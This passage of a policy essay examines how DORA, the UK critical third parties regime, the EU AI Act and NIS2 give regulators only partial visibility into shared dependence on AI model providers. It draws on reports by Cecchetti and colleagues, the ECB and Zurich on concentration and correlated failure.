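A single hospital can't make a provider stagger its updates or reveal which other customers depend on it. Regulators might be able to, and so far they have worked on this mostly in finance.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to report major incidents. European supervisors use the registers to draw up a list of critical suppliers, which they oversee directly. The supervisors can demand information, inspect suppliers and make recommendations. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of its services.

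The first list, from November 2025, had 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank using Claude therefore had a supplier under direct European oversight if it bought the model through Amazon, but not if it bought it from Anthropic. DORA thus reached many AI models through the cloud companies that host them, but only as far as those companies' own services.

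Cecchetti and colleagues read DORA more narrowly still, as covering critical suppliers only for cloud computing and not addressing the systemic risks that suppliers create. The first point seems too strict, since the list of critical suppliers also includes the data company Bloomberg and the consulting firm Accenture. The second is partly right. Supervisors do consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt finance when they compile the list, but the law is mainly about keeping services running and secure. A model could meet that standard while giving every bank the same bad credit assessments.

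In the UK, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party, which lets the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee its services to financial firms. The rules took effect in January 2025 and cover resilience, testing and incident reports. They don't apply to an AI provider until the Treasury designates it. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any company.

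The EU AI Act applies directly to the makers of large models, whichever sectors they sell to. Since August 2025 it has imposed extra duties on makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that includes, by default, any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must test these models, including with simulated attacks. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin to enforce these duties with fines in August 2026.

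These duties come closest to regulating the shared model itself, but the Act does not require providers to stagger updates or hospitals to keep a second model. Cecchetti and colleagues consider existing AI laws insufficient against most sources of systemic risk because the laws mostly protect individuals. This criticism applies less to the duties for the largest models, which cover harm to society as a whole, than to the rest of the Act.

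### Whether any authority sees every sector

Authorities need to know who depends on a model before they can judge the damage its failure would do, but each set of rules gives them only some of this information.

| Rules | What authorities can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Which EU financial firms have contracts with which technology suppliers | Hospitals, grid operators and tax offices |
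| UK critical third parties regime | The services that designated suppliers sell to UK financial firms | Other sectors, and suppliers without a designation |
| EU AI Act, duties for the largest models | Test results, risk assessments and serious incidents for each model | A list of the organisations that depend on it |

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers more sectors. Large organisations in energy, health, transport and public administration have to send national authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. These warnings could reveal a joint failure after it starts, but the directive doesn't require organisations to declare in advance which AI models they use. No authority appears to have a record of AI dependence across all sectors, and even many financial regulators don't collect the data for their own sector.

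The usual tools for studying financial risk can also miss a flaw in an AI model that many banks use. Supervisors test how losses spread with tables of what each bank owes the others, but Cecchetti and colleagues point out that banks using the same flawed model can fail together without owing one another anything. They also observe that a failure in an AI system that runs the electricity grid could quickly become a financial crisis. A supervisor who looked only at banks would have little warning of that.

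Their report links 11 existing features of AI to five sources of financial crisis, such as heavy borrowing and a lack of alternative suppliers. The researchers judge that the difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five, and that the concentration of providers and the similarity of models each contribute to four. These counts don't measure how dangerous each feature is. The researchers believe that existing financial rules are probably sufficient with some adjustment, but that concentrated providers and uniform models may require changes beyond the current framework. The latter point is more relevant here because higher capital requirements for banks would not repair a model.

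Cecchetti and colleagues say that EU authorities responsible for financial stability can't regulate AI providers because the providers aren't financial institutions and most are based outside the EU. They suggest that countries pool their supervision and that supervisors ideally build their own AI systems instead of relying on commercial ones. Avoiding commercial AI is hard, and Cecchetti and colleagues themselves used Google's NotebookLM to draft their report's summary, though they edited the draft extensively.

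The European Central Bank published a paper on AI in finance and the wider economy on 18 November 2026. It found that a common technology can expose banks to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Banks are also exposed through the companies they lend to if AI changes those companies' businesses or if the companies depend on the same few providers. The central bank's researchers called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. The surveys they used differ too much in their definitions and questions to compare directly, so the paper is better evidence of the need for data than of the size of the risk.

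A register of who uses which model would reveal shared providers, but not every shared weakness. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) explains that a November 2026 report by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen uses "concentration" for dependence on the same provider, model or infrastructure. The report uses "correlation" when systems with no common provider fail in similar ways, perhaps because their developers used similar data or designs. A regulator can find concentration, but not correlation, by reading contracts.

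The report sorts AI losses into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how far they could spread. Ordinary insurance can in principle cover the first zone, where losses are limited and understandable. In the fourth, hardly anyone can predict the size or cause of the losses. The report suggests that governments may have to share the largest of these, as some do for terrorism and natural disasters. It advises companies to trace their AI dependence beyond their direct suppliers, limit what the systems may do, and test their own ability to keep working, overrule the AI or switch to something else.

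The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Zurich sells insurance, so it benefits if companies buy more cover and if governments take on the losses it would rather not insure. The distinction between concentration and correlation is a matter of definition, so neither fact undermines it, but the interviews are weak evidence of how common either problem is.

Insurers, unlike sector regulators, receive claims from many kinds of business. According to Cueto, Zurich expects that patterns of correlated failure could first appear in claims, complaints and lawsuits from otherwise separate organisations. An insurer that covered both the hospital and the bank might notice a shared fault before either regulator did, provided its claim forms recorded which model was involved.
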